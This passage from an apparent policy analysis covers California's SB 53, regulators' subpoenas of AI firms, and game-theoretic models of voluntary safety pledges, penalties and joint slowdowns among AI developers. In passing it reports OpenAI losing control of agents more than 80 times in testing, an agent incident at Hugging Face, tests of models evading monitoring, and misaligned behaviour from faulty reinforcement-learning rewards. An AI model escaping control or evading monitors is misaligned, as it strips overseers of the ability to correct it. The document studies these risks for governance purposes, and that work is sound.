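The late-September entries draw on CBS News' *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models* and California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). Each FTC subpoena ran to more than 50 pages and asked for marketing materials, privacy policies and documents about the incidents, which would let the agency compare what the companies told customers with what they did. Engadget's *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures* reported that the agency also planned to seek testimony from top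 executives, and Axios reported later in October that it had demanded testimony from those at Anthropic.

The order of events does not show what prompted the inquiry, since the FTC declined to elaborate and the inquiry is known only to have begun in "summer". It also does not show whether the companies continued to disclose incidents in October, when they knew that regulators were investigating, because of the investigations or despite them.

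California's lawsuit shows how a company's admissions can later be used against it. The complaint relies partly on OpenAI's reports, including its statement to the attorney general that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. Arnold and Llerena warn that as long as reporting remains almost entirely voluntary, companies that volunteer information will attract more scrutiny than those that do not. Requiring every developer to report the same kinds of incident would reduce that disadvantage.

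### Do enforceable promises become weaker promises?

If a developer can be fined for departing from its framework, the easiest way to protect itself is to promise less. SB 53 allows a large developer to change its framework whenever it likes, provided it publishes any material change with a justification within 30 days. The new version can be less strict than the old one, and nobody has to approve the justification.

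Anthropic's response to the law partly fits this worry. In December 2025 it published a separate compliance framework for SB 53 and kept its Responsible Scaling Policy as a voluntary document that could go beyond the law. Two months later it dropped the promise to pause from the voluntary policy. Having two documents lets a company separate its ambitious promises from its legally binding ones, although the ban on misleading statements about catastrophic risk applies to both documents. But Anthropic mainly attributed dropping the promise to competition, and the promise had been in the document less exposed to enforcement.

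AI companies had also begun to loosen their safety frameworks before any law penalized them for breaches. In April 2025, five months before Newsom signed SB 53, OpenAI revised its Preparedness Framework so that it could relax safeguards if a rival released a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. KQED reported in 2026 that the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that grades AI companies on safety, had warned that many of them were quietly walking back commitments. The new laws could explain that trend, but so, equally, could the competition that was already weakening promises in 2025.

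Vague wording has already helped a developer in a dispute about compliance. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had released GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards its framework required for models with high cybersecurity risk. OpenAI told Fortune (2026) that the group had misread the framework, but conceded that the wording was "ambiguous". It said the extra safeguards applied only if a model with high cyber capability could also work autonomously for long periods. The attorney general's office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation. The case shows why a lawyer might now advise against clarifying such a passage, though it is not evidence that SB 53 made companies vaguer, because OpenAI wrote the passage before the bill became law.

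In a contrary example from August 2026, OpenAI announced that its forthcoming Astra model had reached a critical cybersecurity threshold and that the company had paused some internal work until it had stronger security controls (Fortune, 2026). A company trying to empty its rules of content probably would not have volunteered this. But the announcement came about a month after the Hugging Face disclosure, when OpenAI had many other reasons to look careful.

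There is little evidence that companies weaken their safety promises when those promises become enforceable. SB 53 has applied for less than a year, to a handful of companies whose competitive position was changing at the same time. A better test would compare these companies' frameworks clause by clause before and after the law, and do the same for developers too small to be covered by it.

Defenders of these laws can reply that a developer cannot stay silent. SB 53 lists ten subjects that a large developer must cover, so it has to publish some threshold and some account of its safeguards. However, the law sets no minimum level for either, and a developer could comply with a threshold so high that its models never reach it. Arnold and Llerena see the same problem in reporting duties that depend on a company's own risk assessment, because without minimum requirements the company has an incentive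 to do the assessment less rigorously or skip it.

Whistleblower protections fill part of this gap. Under SB 53, a protected employee can report a violation, or a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, to the attorney general. The first ground makes violations more likely to be detected, but the second matters more here because it does not depend on what the company promised. If an employee shows that reporting contributed to the company's retaliation, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have acted the same way anyway. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel.

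But these protections cover only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer outside that group who notices a skipped test must rely on California's general whistleblower law. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, criticised late amendments for narrowing eligibility and weakening the safeguards that critics of the industry had sought.

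## A model of an AI race in which developers may sign a punishable safety pledge

California's and New York's laws bind large developers whether or not they agree. In the 2021 model by Han and colleagues, competing developers can choose whether to sign a pledge that carries a penalty. The model is very simplified, but readers can follow most of its arithmetic by hand and see which part of the benefit comes from the penalty and which from the pledge itself.

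### The race before anyone can sign

The underlying race comes from an earlier paper, *To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019), in which two developers compete to be first to dominate some area of AI. The race is W steps long, where W is 100 in the main examples. In each round a developer works either safely or unsafely. Safe work costs 1 and moves the developer forward one step. Unsafe work costs nothing and moves the developer forward s steps, where s is 1.5. In every round the two also share a market worth 4, in proportion to their speeds. Whoever finishes first wins a prize B of 10,000, which they split if they finish together.

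Unsafe work carries a risk of disaster, which wipes out everything the developer has earned. The risk is p_r for a developer that is unsafe in every round and half of that for one that is unsafe half the time. In the slightly simplified version that Han and colleagues used in 2021, a developer's average earnings per round are:

| | Rival always safe | Rival always unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Always safe | 51 | 0.6 |
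| Always unsafe | 152.4 × (1 − p_r) | 77 × (1 − p_r) |

Two safe developers finish in 100 rounds and split the prize, so each gets 50 a round, plus 1 from the market after paying for safety. An unsafe developer facing a safe one finishes in two-thirds of the time and wins the whole prize, so it gets 150 a round, plus 2.4 from the market. Two unsafe developers split the prize, so each gets 75 a round, plus 2 from the market.

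The market income is tiny beside the prize, so it can be left out when comparing the two kinds of race. Two safe developers then earn B/2W each, and two unsafe ones earn (1 − p_r) × sB/2W. Both do better by being safe when

p_r > 1 − 1/s

which is about 0.33 when s is 1.5.

The developers in the model do not work this out. They belong to a population of 100, meet one another in pairs, and now and then compare their earnings with someone else's. The larger the other's advantage, the more likely they are to copy its strategy, and occasionally one tries something at random. In a large population, this process favours whichever strategy would earn more against an even mix of the two. A safe developer earns B/2W from a safe rival and almost nothing from an unsafe one. An unsafe developer earns (1 − p_r) × sB/W from a safe rival and half that from an unsafe one, which adds up to (1 − p_r) × 3sB/2W.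 Safety therefore spreads only when

p_r > 1 − 1/(3s)

or about 0.78.

Developers earn most by being unsafe when the risk is below 0.33 and by being safe when it is above 0.78, and in both cases imitation leads them to do so. Between these thresholds they face the same prisoner's dilemma as developers A and B, because both would gain from safety but imitation makes them unsafe. At a risk of 0.6, for example, two safe developers earn 51 each and two unsafe ones about 31, but a developer that is unsafe against a safe rival earns 61.

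At the upper end of the dilemma region, where the risk is above about 0.67, a developer whose rival is safe earns more by staying safe too. It acts unsafely only because it expects its rival to do so, so reassurance about the rival might be enough to keep it safe. At a risk of 0.6, by contrast, a developer gains by cheating even if it fully trusts its rival.

These thresholds apply to a short race for a large prize. Han and colleagues found in 2019 that when the prize is so distant that income earned during the race matters more, safe strategies spread without intervention. At some levels of risk in these longer races, the developers would earn more by taking more chances.

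### Five ways to treat a pledge

One remedy is to punish unsafe work wherever it occurs. *Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2020) models this by letting safe developers slow down any rival that was unsafe in the previous round, though doing so also slows the punisher. A real developer might punish a rival by reporting misconduct to the authorities or the press, or by refusing to collaborate. In the model, punishment could reduce unsafe work in the dilemma region. But when it slowed the rival a lot and the punisher only a little, it also suppressed fast development when the risk was low, even though both developers would have earned more by taking the chance. To avoid this, an enforcer would have to know the risk beforehand, which nobody does with a new technology.

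The 2021 model makes punishment depend on a promise. Before the race, each developer decides whether to sign a pledge to work safely in every round. The pledge takes effect only if both sign, signing has a cost, and only signers can be punished. Han and colleagues gave the population five strategies:

| Strategy | Signs? | Conduct if both sign | Conduct if there is no pledge | Punishes a cheat? |
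|---|---|---|---|---|
| Punisher | Yes | Safe | Unsafe | Yes |
| Non-punishing signer | Yes | Safe | Unsafe | No |
| Cheat | Yes | Unsafe | Unsafe | No |
| Open risk-taker | No | – | Unsafe | No |
| Safe outsider | No | – | Safe | No |

The non-punishing signer is a second-order free rider: it keeps the pledge but leaves the cost of punishing violators to others.

The penalty is a loss of speed. In the main examples, it cuts the cheat's speed from 1.5 to 0.5. With peer punishment, the other signer imposes the penalty and loses some speed by doing so. With institutional punishment, a body outside the race, such as the European Union or the United Nations, imposes it, so no competitor loses speed by punishing. The model then has no punisher strategy, which leaves four strategies.

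### Why nobody has to measure the risk

When a punisher meets an open risk-taker, no pledge takes effect because only one of them has signed. Both work unsafely and each earns 77 × (1 − p_r), the same as two open risk-takers earn from each other. Two punishers work safely and each earns 51 minus the cost of signing. Signers therefore lose nothing by meeting outsiders, and they earn more than open risk-takers whenever 51 minus the signing cost is greater than 77 × (1 − p_r). Apart from the signing cost, this is the condition for safety to be better for both developers. The risk at which imitation begins to favour safety over open risk-taking drops from about 0.78 to about 0.33.

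At a risk of 0.6, signers earn 51 from each other while outsiders earn 31, so signing spreads. At a risk of 0.2, outsiders earn about 62, so developers refuse to sign and keep taking risks that benefit them. The simulations by Han and colleagues show the same pattern. Open risk-takers predominate when the risk is low, and punishers predominate in the lower part of the dilemma region. At higher risks, most developers act safely anyway.

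Signers don't need the penalty to protect them from outsiders, because they promise to be safe only towards others who promise the same. The penalty is needed to deter cheats, which sign so that honest signers will be safe towards them and then break the pledge. Without the penalty, a cheat would earn 61 against an honest signer at a risk of 0.6, and cheating would spread. In the version published in 2022, Han and colleagues therefore call sanctioning essential and distinguish their proposal from "soft law", voluntary codes that governments do not directly enforce.

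The paper also points out that its comparison case, in which unsafe work is punished without any pledge, is equivalent to making every developer sign the pledge. The model thus compares a voluntary rule with a compulsory one that carries the same penalty. The voluntary rule does better when risk is low because developers can decline it.

### When punishing costs too much

Han and colleagues compared two amounts of speed that a developer might lose by punishing a cheat. With the smaller loss, 0.3, the punisher moves at 0.7 and the cheat at 0.5. The cheat has a small lead from the first round, before the punishment starts, but needs about 198 rounds to finish. The punisher needs about 142, so it wins the whole prize. An honest signer that didn't punish would lose the race, so punishing is in its own interest here.

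When punishing a cheat takes 1 unit of speed, the punisher stops moving altogether. The cheat still moves slowly, so it finishes and takes the prize unless a disaster intervenes. At a risk of 0.6, the punishment cuts the cheat's expected prize from 60 a round to about 20. But the punisher earns almost nothing, and safe work still lowers its payoff, so it ends up slightly worse off than a signer that let the cheat go. Signers that never punish can therefore displace those that do, a form of second-order free riding, and cheats then face less punishment. In the simulations, cheats survived when punishers gave up this much speed, and the pledge reduced unsafe work by less than when they gave up less.

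This is a problem of credibility. Punishers in the model always carry out their threat, but when doing so severely harms them, fewer developers remain punishers. Han and colleagues suggest looking for penalties that do less harm to the punisher, such as damage to a violator's public reputation.

Institutional punishment avoids the problem because no competitor bears the burden of punishing. Like peer punishment, it reduced unsafe work in the dilemma region without suppressing risk-taking when the risk was low. Halving the penalty to 0.5, which only slows a cheating developer to the speed of an honest one, weakened the effect in the dilemma region. However, the institution in the model costs nothing to run and always acts, and Han and colleagues leave its costs to later work.

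A penalty of 1 removes two-thirds of the cheat's speed. A government or a supplier of computing power might be able to slow an AI developer that much, but a rival that complained to the press probably could not.

### Hidden breaches, public harm and more than two developers

In the model, every breach is visible by the next round and every punisher acts on it, so the chances of detection and punishment are both 1 in the deterrence condition. The 2019 version included a chance of being found out, but an unsafe developer who was caught lost only that round's market income, which matters little when the prize is large. Discovery matters much more under a pledge because it triggers the penalty.

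A rough extension of the model estimates how likely discovery must be to deter cheating. It assumes that punishing a breach barely sets back the punisher, and that a breach is discovered either immediately or never. At a disaster risk of 0.6, a developer gains by cheating a rival that keeps the pledge and punishes breaches if the chance of discovery is below about 16 per cent. At a risk of 0.4, the threshold is about 45 per cent. Detection has to be better when the technology is less dangerous, because the fear of an accident then deters cheating less.

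Penalties also require someone willing to look for breaches. *Both eyes open* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2023) adds private inspectors that developers must hire. A good inspector spends 1 on better tools and catches an unsafe developer 60 per cent of the time, while a poor one spends nothing and catches nobody. Developers can see which kind they have. If the government pays inspectors only for the violators they catch, the scheme fails. Developers behave safely under a good inspector, so that inspector earns no bounties and stops investing, and the developers return to unsafe work. The scheme worked better when the government paid every inspector 1.2 per developer and took the money back if it later found that the inspector had missed a violation. Most inspectors in the dilemma region then invested, but the government still needed its own way to find missed violations. An auditor hired under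 the White House accord could face similar incentives, so the terms of its pay may matter as much as its skill.

Monitoring can also cost so much that nobody signs. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) derives two conditions for an agreement between two countries: monitoring must be intense enough to make cheating unprofitable, but cheap enough that each country still prefers the agreement to a race.

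A more serious weakness is that the model leaves out harm to anyone outside the race. When it classes low-risk unsafe work as collectively better, it counts only the developers' earnings. A disaster destroys the earnings of the developer that caused it, and Han and colleagues found that letting it hurt the other racers as well did not move the boundaries in a short race. Suppose the public also loses 100 in a disaster, on the same scale on which a safe developer earns 51. Safety then becomes better for everyone taken together once the risk exceeds about 15 per cent, but developers still have no reason to sign until it reaches about a third. Between those two levels, a voluntary pledge would not stop unsafe work, even though stopping it would be better overall. The freedom to decline is therefore an advantage only if the developers who decline bear most of the risk.

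In the model, the risk is fixed, and developers respond to it by copying those who do well over many races. That may be reasonable for products that fail often and do little harm, but it is less reasonable for an accident that happens once and leaves no chance to learn, or for a field with half a dozen leading companies instead of 100. Bova and colleagues, who use the same method, acknowledge that large companies may look further ahead and imitate less.

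The 2021 model also covers only pledges between two developers. Han and colleagues found that as the number of racers increases, the dilemma region grows until the region where safety spreads unaided disappears, because a larger group is more likely to include one unsafe developer, which then wins. A pledge among many developers would need a rule for when some refuse to sign. One refusal would release everyone if the pledge required all to sign, while a developer that refused may win the race if the pledge still bound the others.

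Developers in the model punish only real breaches. But if a developer could halt an honest rival by giving up only 0.3 of its own speed, it would also be tempted to make a false accusation, because that would win it the prize. Han and colleagues noted in 2020 that a developer might slow its competitors for selfish reasons, for instance with a cyberattack, but they did not model this.

Finally, the penalty in the model changes only the developers' speeds. Developers do not respond to the threat by keeping fewer records or turning auditors away, and the threat cannot crowd out trust or a sense of duty, because the modelled developers have neither. The model is therefore evidence about breaches and participation, but not about openness, where critics expect penalties to do most of their damage.

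### Paying developers to sign

A penalty does not directly affect a developer that refuses to sign. Han (2021) examined this limit in *Institutional Incentives for the Evolution of Committed Cooperation*, using a simpler game that is played once. Two players who cooperate earn 1 each, two who defect earn 0, and a player who defects against a cooperator earns 2 while the cooperator loses 1. Before playing, they can sign a pledge to cooperate, and if both sign, they share its cost.

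Two signers who keep the pledge therefore earn 1 minus half its cost, while two defectors who refuse to sign earn 0. A heavier penalty changes neither figure, because it applies only to signers who break the pledge. If the pledge costs more than 2, refusing is better however severe the penalty. A reward for keeping the pledge raises that limit to 4 if the reward is 1, and to 6 if it is 2.

Rewarding compliance produced more cooperation than punishing breaches when both had the same, sufficiently large budget per player. Han also tried spending part of the budget on everyone willing to sign, whether or not they later complied. This usually raised cooperation, most of all when the rest of the budget paid for punishment. The share worth spending on signing rose with the cost of the pledge. When that share was too large, too little remained for enforcement, and players who signed and then defected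 took over.

The European code of practice offers its signatories simpler compliance, which is a modest reward of this kind. The model assumes that a given sum is equally effective as a reward or as a penalty. But larger rewards could be expensive, because every party that complies has to be paid, whereas a penalty that deters everyone is never imposed. Han accepts that rewards may cost more once compliance is common.

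Parties can also sign and then leave, as Anthropic in effect did when it rewrote its promise to pause. Song and Han (2025), in *Emergence of Cooperation and Commitment in Optional Prisoner's Dilemma*, let players leave after signing, for a payoff between those of mutual defection and mutual cooperation. Being free to leave made players slightly more willing to sign, but once signing reduced their payoff even slightly, most players left and cooperation fell almost to zero.

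Song and Han then compared two rewards. The strict reward went only to signers who cooperated, and in their main example a strict reward above about 0.75 moved the population from defection to cooperation. The flexible reward also went to signers who left, so some players signed, left and collected it. The flexible reward could still produce higher total earnings than the strict one when leaving was valuable and the budget was small. Song and Han did not test penalties, but signers can also avoid a penalty that applies only to breach by leaving.

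### People and language models in the same race

Two studies from 2026 had real people play a version of this race. The experiment by Fernández Domingos and Han used the model's payoffs for each round. Players earned 1 each if both were safe and 2 each if both were unsafe. If only one was unsafe, that player earned 2.4 and the other earned 0.6. The leader at the end won 100. Races lasted nine rounds on average, and only the winner, or players tied for first place, could suffer the setback that wiped out their earnings.

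The participants, recruited online, did not behave like the developers in the model. With its usual settings, an evolutionary model of the experiment predicts unsafe choices 99 per cent of the time when the maximum risk is 10 per cent, 98 per cent when it is 60 and 2 per cent when it is 90. The participants did not switch to safe choices in this way, and their attitudes to risk, measured beforehand, did not predict their choices. To match their behaviour, Fernández Domingos and Han had to make imitation much noisier, so that differences in earnings had little influence on it. If developers resemble these participants, the sharp thresholds at 0.33 and 0.78 would become gradual, and a penalty just large enough to deter breaches in the model might change little in practice.

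The rival's previous move mattered more. Among participants who were level with their rival and had just chosen safely, the odds of an unsafe choice were nearly twice as high if the rival had just chosen unsafely, although the experiment cannot establish that one player's move caused the other's. The pledge in the 2021 model relies on similar conditional behaviour, because signers restrain themselves only towards other signers.

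The second study, *Humans Are More Diverse*, gave the same two-player race to seven language models and compared 60 records of play from each with 340 from the human experiment. The average shares of unsafe choices in the first five rounds included:

| Player | Unsafe choices |
|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 17% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 22% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 33% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 54% |
| People | 56% |
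| Gemini-3-Flash | 73% |
| Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite | 83% |

The remaining model, Gemini-3.5-Flash-Lite, fell between the other two Gemini models. GPT-5.4-nano came close to the human average, but its choices followed no single strong pattern. People's choices depended mainly on their rival's last move. In further races among three to five copies of a model, unsafe play did not rise steadily with the number of players, although the theory suggests it would.

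It is also unclear how well language models understand the race. The researchers gave a detailed comprehension test to a small model outside the group of seven, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. It recalled the rules correctly 97 per cent of the time but calculated expected payoffs correctly only 17 per cent of the time, so an unsafe move by such a model may be an arithmetic mistake rather than a strategy. Describing the same game differently could also change the model's choices.

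Neither study included a pledge or a penalty, so the central prediction of the 2021 model, that a punishable voluntary pledge makes a race safer, remains untested in this setting. A direct test would add a signing stage before the first round and let signers give up 0.3 or 1 to slow a player who cheats. Fernández Domingos and Han list commitment, monitoring and liability among the most important extensions.

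## Joint slowdowns in which the penalty is a return to racing

In Han and colleagues' model, a developer can slow down a rival that cheats. Real developers have few ways to do that, but those that have agreed to slow down together have a simpler penalty. If one breaks the agreement, the others can start racing again. Economists call this a trigger strategy, because each party cooperates only until it sees a breach. Several AI leaders proposed joint slowdowns in 2026. Any voluntary version of their plans would carry this penalty, written or not, because the companies could speed up again.

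### What the proposals of 2026 provide for a breach

In July 2026 more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed "Pacing the Frontier", a statement asking the US government to help build the tools for slowing AI development if that ever became necessary (Fortune, 2026). Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, was among the signatories. On 12 September, in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) proposed three steps for slowing development without stopping it. First, each company would give outside evaluators permanent, employee-like access. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Finally, their governments would seek an agreement with authoritarian states.

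The evaluators would check whether companies kept their commitments and would report incidents, but Amodei's outline of the three steps does not say what would follow a breach. He considered regulation the most effective method because it "covers even those who are unwilling to cooperate voluntarily" (quoted in The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel*). Under regulation, any penalty would come from the law, not the agreement. Because laws take time, he wanted companies to set standards among themselves in the meantime.

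On 30 November, Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, sketched a law in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. According to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026), it would let the government block models it judged unsafe, and it might make companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to develop the next one. Blocking a model would penalise its developer, but more for failing a test than for breaking a promise. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, supported the requirements for risk reports and testing but could not see what would give them "teeth".

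OpenAI published its own proposal the same day. NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) summarises the two principles that Sam Altman and Greg Brockman suggested. The industry would set limits on how far AI may exceed human intelligence and raise them over time, and a developer would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before passing each limit. The company said it had paused training and evaluation of its most capable models in September at a "real competitive cost". InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) notes that the proposal leaves open how the limits would be enforced and what role governments would play.

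Anthropic co-founder Jared Kaplan published the company's reply on 4 December. It covered how to measure a model's capability but not what to do about a developer that exceeded the limit. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, had already told Fortune (2026) that the industry needed "predictable, verifiable pacing" instead of ad hoc decisions to slow down.

### Recognising a breach

The dispute over measurement matters because a penalty needs a measurable trigger. OpenAI proposed using perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, alongside other evaluations. Lower perplexity means better prediction. Developers usually track the logarithm of perplexity, called pretraining loss, while they train a model on large amounts of text. They then train the model further with reinforcement learning, which rewards it for solving problems.

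Kaplan objected that reinforcement learning can make a model much more capable without changing its pretraining loss. IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* reports the figures he gave for four OpenAI models, together with their scores on a capability index that Anthropic uses internally:

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
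| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

If developers had agreed not to build a model with a loss below 0.89, GPT-4.5 would have been below the limit but the more capable o3 would not. A penalty for breaching the limit would have applied to the wrong model, and it would have encouraged developers to rely more on reinforcement learning, which Kaplan warned can itself produce misaligned behaviour when the rewards are faulty.

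A rival would also struggle to prove a breach. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz welcomed the published figures but noted that scores vary with the training data and with how a model splits text into units. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, accepts that comparisons between companies are difficult, and InfoCom adds that outsiders cannot verify OpenAI's figures because they come from its internal code. Altman and Brockman wanted standards that could be applied consistently but, according to Infobae's *OpenAI sobre la superinteligencia* (2026), conceded that interpreting them would take some judgement. An independent arbitrator might make that judgement, but under a trigger strategy a competitor makes it when deciding whether it may start racing again.

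Kaplan preferred a combination of measures, including capability tests on finished models, tests of whether models can evade monitoring, and outside auditors inside the companies. Together they would describe a model better than one number, but a breach would be harder to define if the measures disagreed. He also suggested a delay before a company uses a new model to build its successor. It is easier to attach a penalty to that rule, because an evaluator with access to the company's systems could compare two dates.

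Verifying a joint slowdown would require access inside data centres. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?* criticises Amodei for modelling his approach on SALT, the US–Soviet talks that led to limits on nuclear missiles. The two sides could count missiles by satellite, but a data centre training a new model looks from outside much like one answering users' questions.

### Two developers and a rising safety threshold

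Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, ask when two profit-seeking developers would slow down without a government making them, assuming everyone can see a breach. Each developer chooses its speed at every moment, from 0 (pausing) to 1 (racing), and its capability is the sum of its past progress. A safety threshold, which represents the state of alignment research or of society's preparations, rises at a fixed speed g between 0 and 1.

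While the more capable developer stays at or below the threshold, there is no danger. Once it goes above, both developers face the same risk of a disaster that permanently ends their profits. Pacing means advancing at speed g, exactly along the threshold. Before any disaster, a developer's profit per unit of time is

e^(α × own capability − β × rival's capability)

where α is larger than β, so both earn more if both advance equally. They discount future profits at a rate r.

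One of the paper's examples uses α = 2, β = 1, r = 3 and g = 0.5, with a risk that grows as the leader moves further above the threshold. The arithmetic is simpler with a constant hazard, which is not the paper's choice. Let the hazard be 0.7 per unit of time whenever the leader is above the threshold. Racing for one unit of time then carries a disaster risk of about 50 per cent. If developers A and B start level at the threshold and each chooses once and for all, A's total earnings, measured in units of time at the initial rate of profit, are:

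| | B paces | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A paces | 0.400 | 0.270 |
| A races | 0.455 | 0.370 |

Each entry is 1 ÷ (discount rate + hazard − growth rate of A's profit), where the hazard is zero unless someone races. When both pace, profits grow at 0.5, which gives 1 ÷ (3 − 0.5) = 0.400. When both race, profits grow at 1, which gives 1 ÷ (3 + 0.7 − 1) = 0.370. These permanent choices form another prisoner's dilemma. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) also described the companies' position that way.

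But a developer in the model can watch its rival and change speed, instead of choosing once and for all. Fudenberg and Koh show that the result then depends on how the hazard compares with two cutoffs. The lower cutoff is (1 − g)(α − β), the extra profit growth that developers gain by racing together instead of pacing together. The upper cutoff is (1 − g)α, the profit growth a developer gives up by pacing when its rival's progress is fixed. In the example, the cutoffs are 0.5 and 1.

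Below 0.5, joint racing is more profitable than joint pacing, and no agreement to pace can last. Between 0.5 and 1, both racing and pacing are stable, meaning that neither developer gains by changing its plan alone. Which one prevails depends on what the developers expect of each other, so even an agreement with no separate penalty could help by settling those expectations. Above 1, pacing is stable and permanent racing is not, because a developer slightly ahead would rather pace for a while even if its rival kept racing.

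### Why the threat of racing is believable

With a hazard of 0.7, the example falls in the middle region. Suppose A and B adopt the harshest trigger strategy, under which both pace until either departs from the plan, and then both race forever. If B notices a breach immediately, A cannot earn the 0.455 it would get from racing while B continued to pace. A gets 0.400 if both pace and 0.370 if both race, so it keeps the agreement.

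B also has good reason to carry out the threat. Once A is racing permanently, B earns 0.370 by racing and only 0.270 by continuing to pace. B's restraint would not make the world safer either, because A sets the level of risk by moving ahead alone. Unlike punishment in Han and colleagues' model, racing leaves the punisher better off than if it had ignored the breach, as long as the cheat would have kept racing anyway.

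The threat of a return to racing does not deter breaches below the lower cutoff, because both developers prefer to race there. For example, at a hazard of 0.3, joint racing is worth 0.435 and pacing is still worth 0.400, even though racing for one unit of time has about a 26 per cent chance of causing disaster. The developers in the model count only the profits they would lose in a disaster. Fudenberg and Koh note that pacing would be easier to sustain if developers also considered the harm to society.

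Faster safety research also helps, because a developer then gives up less growth by pacing. If g rose from 0.5 to 0.7, the cutoffs would fall to 0.3 and 0.6, and a hazard of 0.7 would exceed both.

### How a delay in detection weakens the threat

Companies do not see each other's latest models. In the last part of their analysis, Fudenberg and Koh assume that a developer keeps each new model internal for a fixed time L before deploying it. Until then, the rival cannot observe the model, and the model produces neither profit nor risk. This detection lag lets a developer that cheats race unnoticed and build a lead of (1 − g)L, which it keeps even after its rival starts racing too.

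With the example's numbers, the paper's formula reduces to an average of two entries in the earnings table. Cheating is worth

0.455 × (1 − w) + 0.370 × w, where w = e^(−2.2L)

If the rival reacts immediately, w is 1 and cheating is worth 0.370. As the lag grows, w shrinks and the value of cheating approaches 0.455, as if the rival never reacted. Pacing holds only while cheating is worth no more than 0.400, which requires a lag of about 0.20 or less:

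| Lag | Value of cheating | Gain over pacing |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.370 | −0.030 |
| 0.1 | 0.387 | −0.013 |
| 0.5 | 0.427 | 0.027 |
| 1 | 0.445 | 0.045 |
| Rival never reacts | 0.455 | 0.055 |

The model does not specify how long a unit of time is. If developers discounted profits at 30 per cent a year, a unit would be ten years, the hazard would be 7 per cent a year and the longest tolerable lag would be about two years. Nobody has estimated these quantities for real developers, so the two-year figure is not grounds for reassurance.

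When the hazard is at or above the upper cutoff, pacing can survive any lag, because a developer would want to pace even without the threat of a return to racing. Below the lower cutoff, pacing fails however short the lag. Better monitoring therefore makes a difference only when the hazard is between the cutoffs.

Fudenberg and Koh conclude that developers could benefit from committing to reveal internal progress before deployment, for example through embedded evaluators like those Amodei proposes. An evaluator shortens the lag only if the rival also hears about the breach, which the White House accord does not ensure. Evaluators have also had less access than promised. Mowshowitz writes that companies have let them in but not given them full employee-like access, partly to protect intellectual property.

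The formal model's assumption that an AI model is harmless until deployment is hard to defend. Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* states that about 95 per cent of the agents in the Hugging Face incident ran on an internal research model. Internal models can also help to build their successors, which was one of Amodei's two reasons for wanting to slow down. Both facts make a hidden breach more dangerous than it is in the formal model, and the second also makes it more valuable to the cheat. A developer could also keep an AI model internal for longer to conceal its lead, whereas the formal model keeps the lag the same however severe the penalty.

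### Forgiving a breach, or fining it

A return to racing is an unusual penalty because it recreates the danger the agreement was meant to prevent. In the example, it lowers both developers' earnings from 0.400 to 0.370, so the punisher loses as much as the cheat. Disaster becomes certain if the race never ends, and the public, which broke no promise, is exposed to it too. With more than two parties, the penalty also falls on innocent ones. If one of the White House accord's six signatories broke a joint slowdown and the rest resumed racing, the other five would suffer for its breach.

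The parties may therefore prefer to renegotiate. Suppose B discovers a small breach before either developer has moved far beyond the threshold. Both would still earn more by pacing than by racing, so A can apologise and propose that they return to pacing, and B gains by accepting. But if A expects forgiveness, it has less reason to keep the agreement. B's threat to race was believable because A was assumed to go on racing, and that assumption no longer holds if A offers to return to pacing. The model does not include such bargaining.

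Its formulas suggest how long the offer would stay attractive. Suppose the developers are level, can see each other's progress and have begun to race. To return to pacing, they must pause until the safety threshold catches up, and during the pause the hazard remains while their profits stop growing. With the example's values, pausing is worthwhile only if they have raced for less than about 0.07 units of time, or roughly eight months if a unit is ten years. After that, each would earn more by continuing to race. The threat is therefore weakest just after a breach, when both want to forgive it, and the punishment becomes permanent soon afterwards. Permanent punishment is especially worrying if the supposed breach was a misreading of an ambiguous measure such as perplexity.

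A shorter race would do less damage but, like the brief suspensions in Downs and colleagues' tariff example, it would also deter less.

A fine could replace some of the threat of racing. Fudenberg and Koh do not consider fines, but their example can easily be extended to include one. At a lag of 0.5, cheating is worth 0.427 and pacing 0.400. A fine of about 0.027, payable when the rival first sees the breach, would cancel the gain from cheating and make pacing stable again. The fine can be this small, less than 7 per cent of what a developer earns by pacing, because it only has to cover the part of the gain that the threat of racing does not offset. If the developer expected to escape payment six times out of ten, the fine would have to be about 0.066.

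To deter A without the threat of a return to racing, the fine would have to exceed what A gains by cheating when B never reacts. It would need to be slightly more than 0.055, about twice the fine needed alongside that threat. B could then promise to keep pacing, and A would still have no reason to cheat. In practice the agreement would also have to make A stop, because a developer that had paid a single fine could go on racing with its lead intact.

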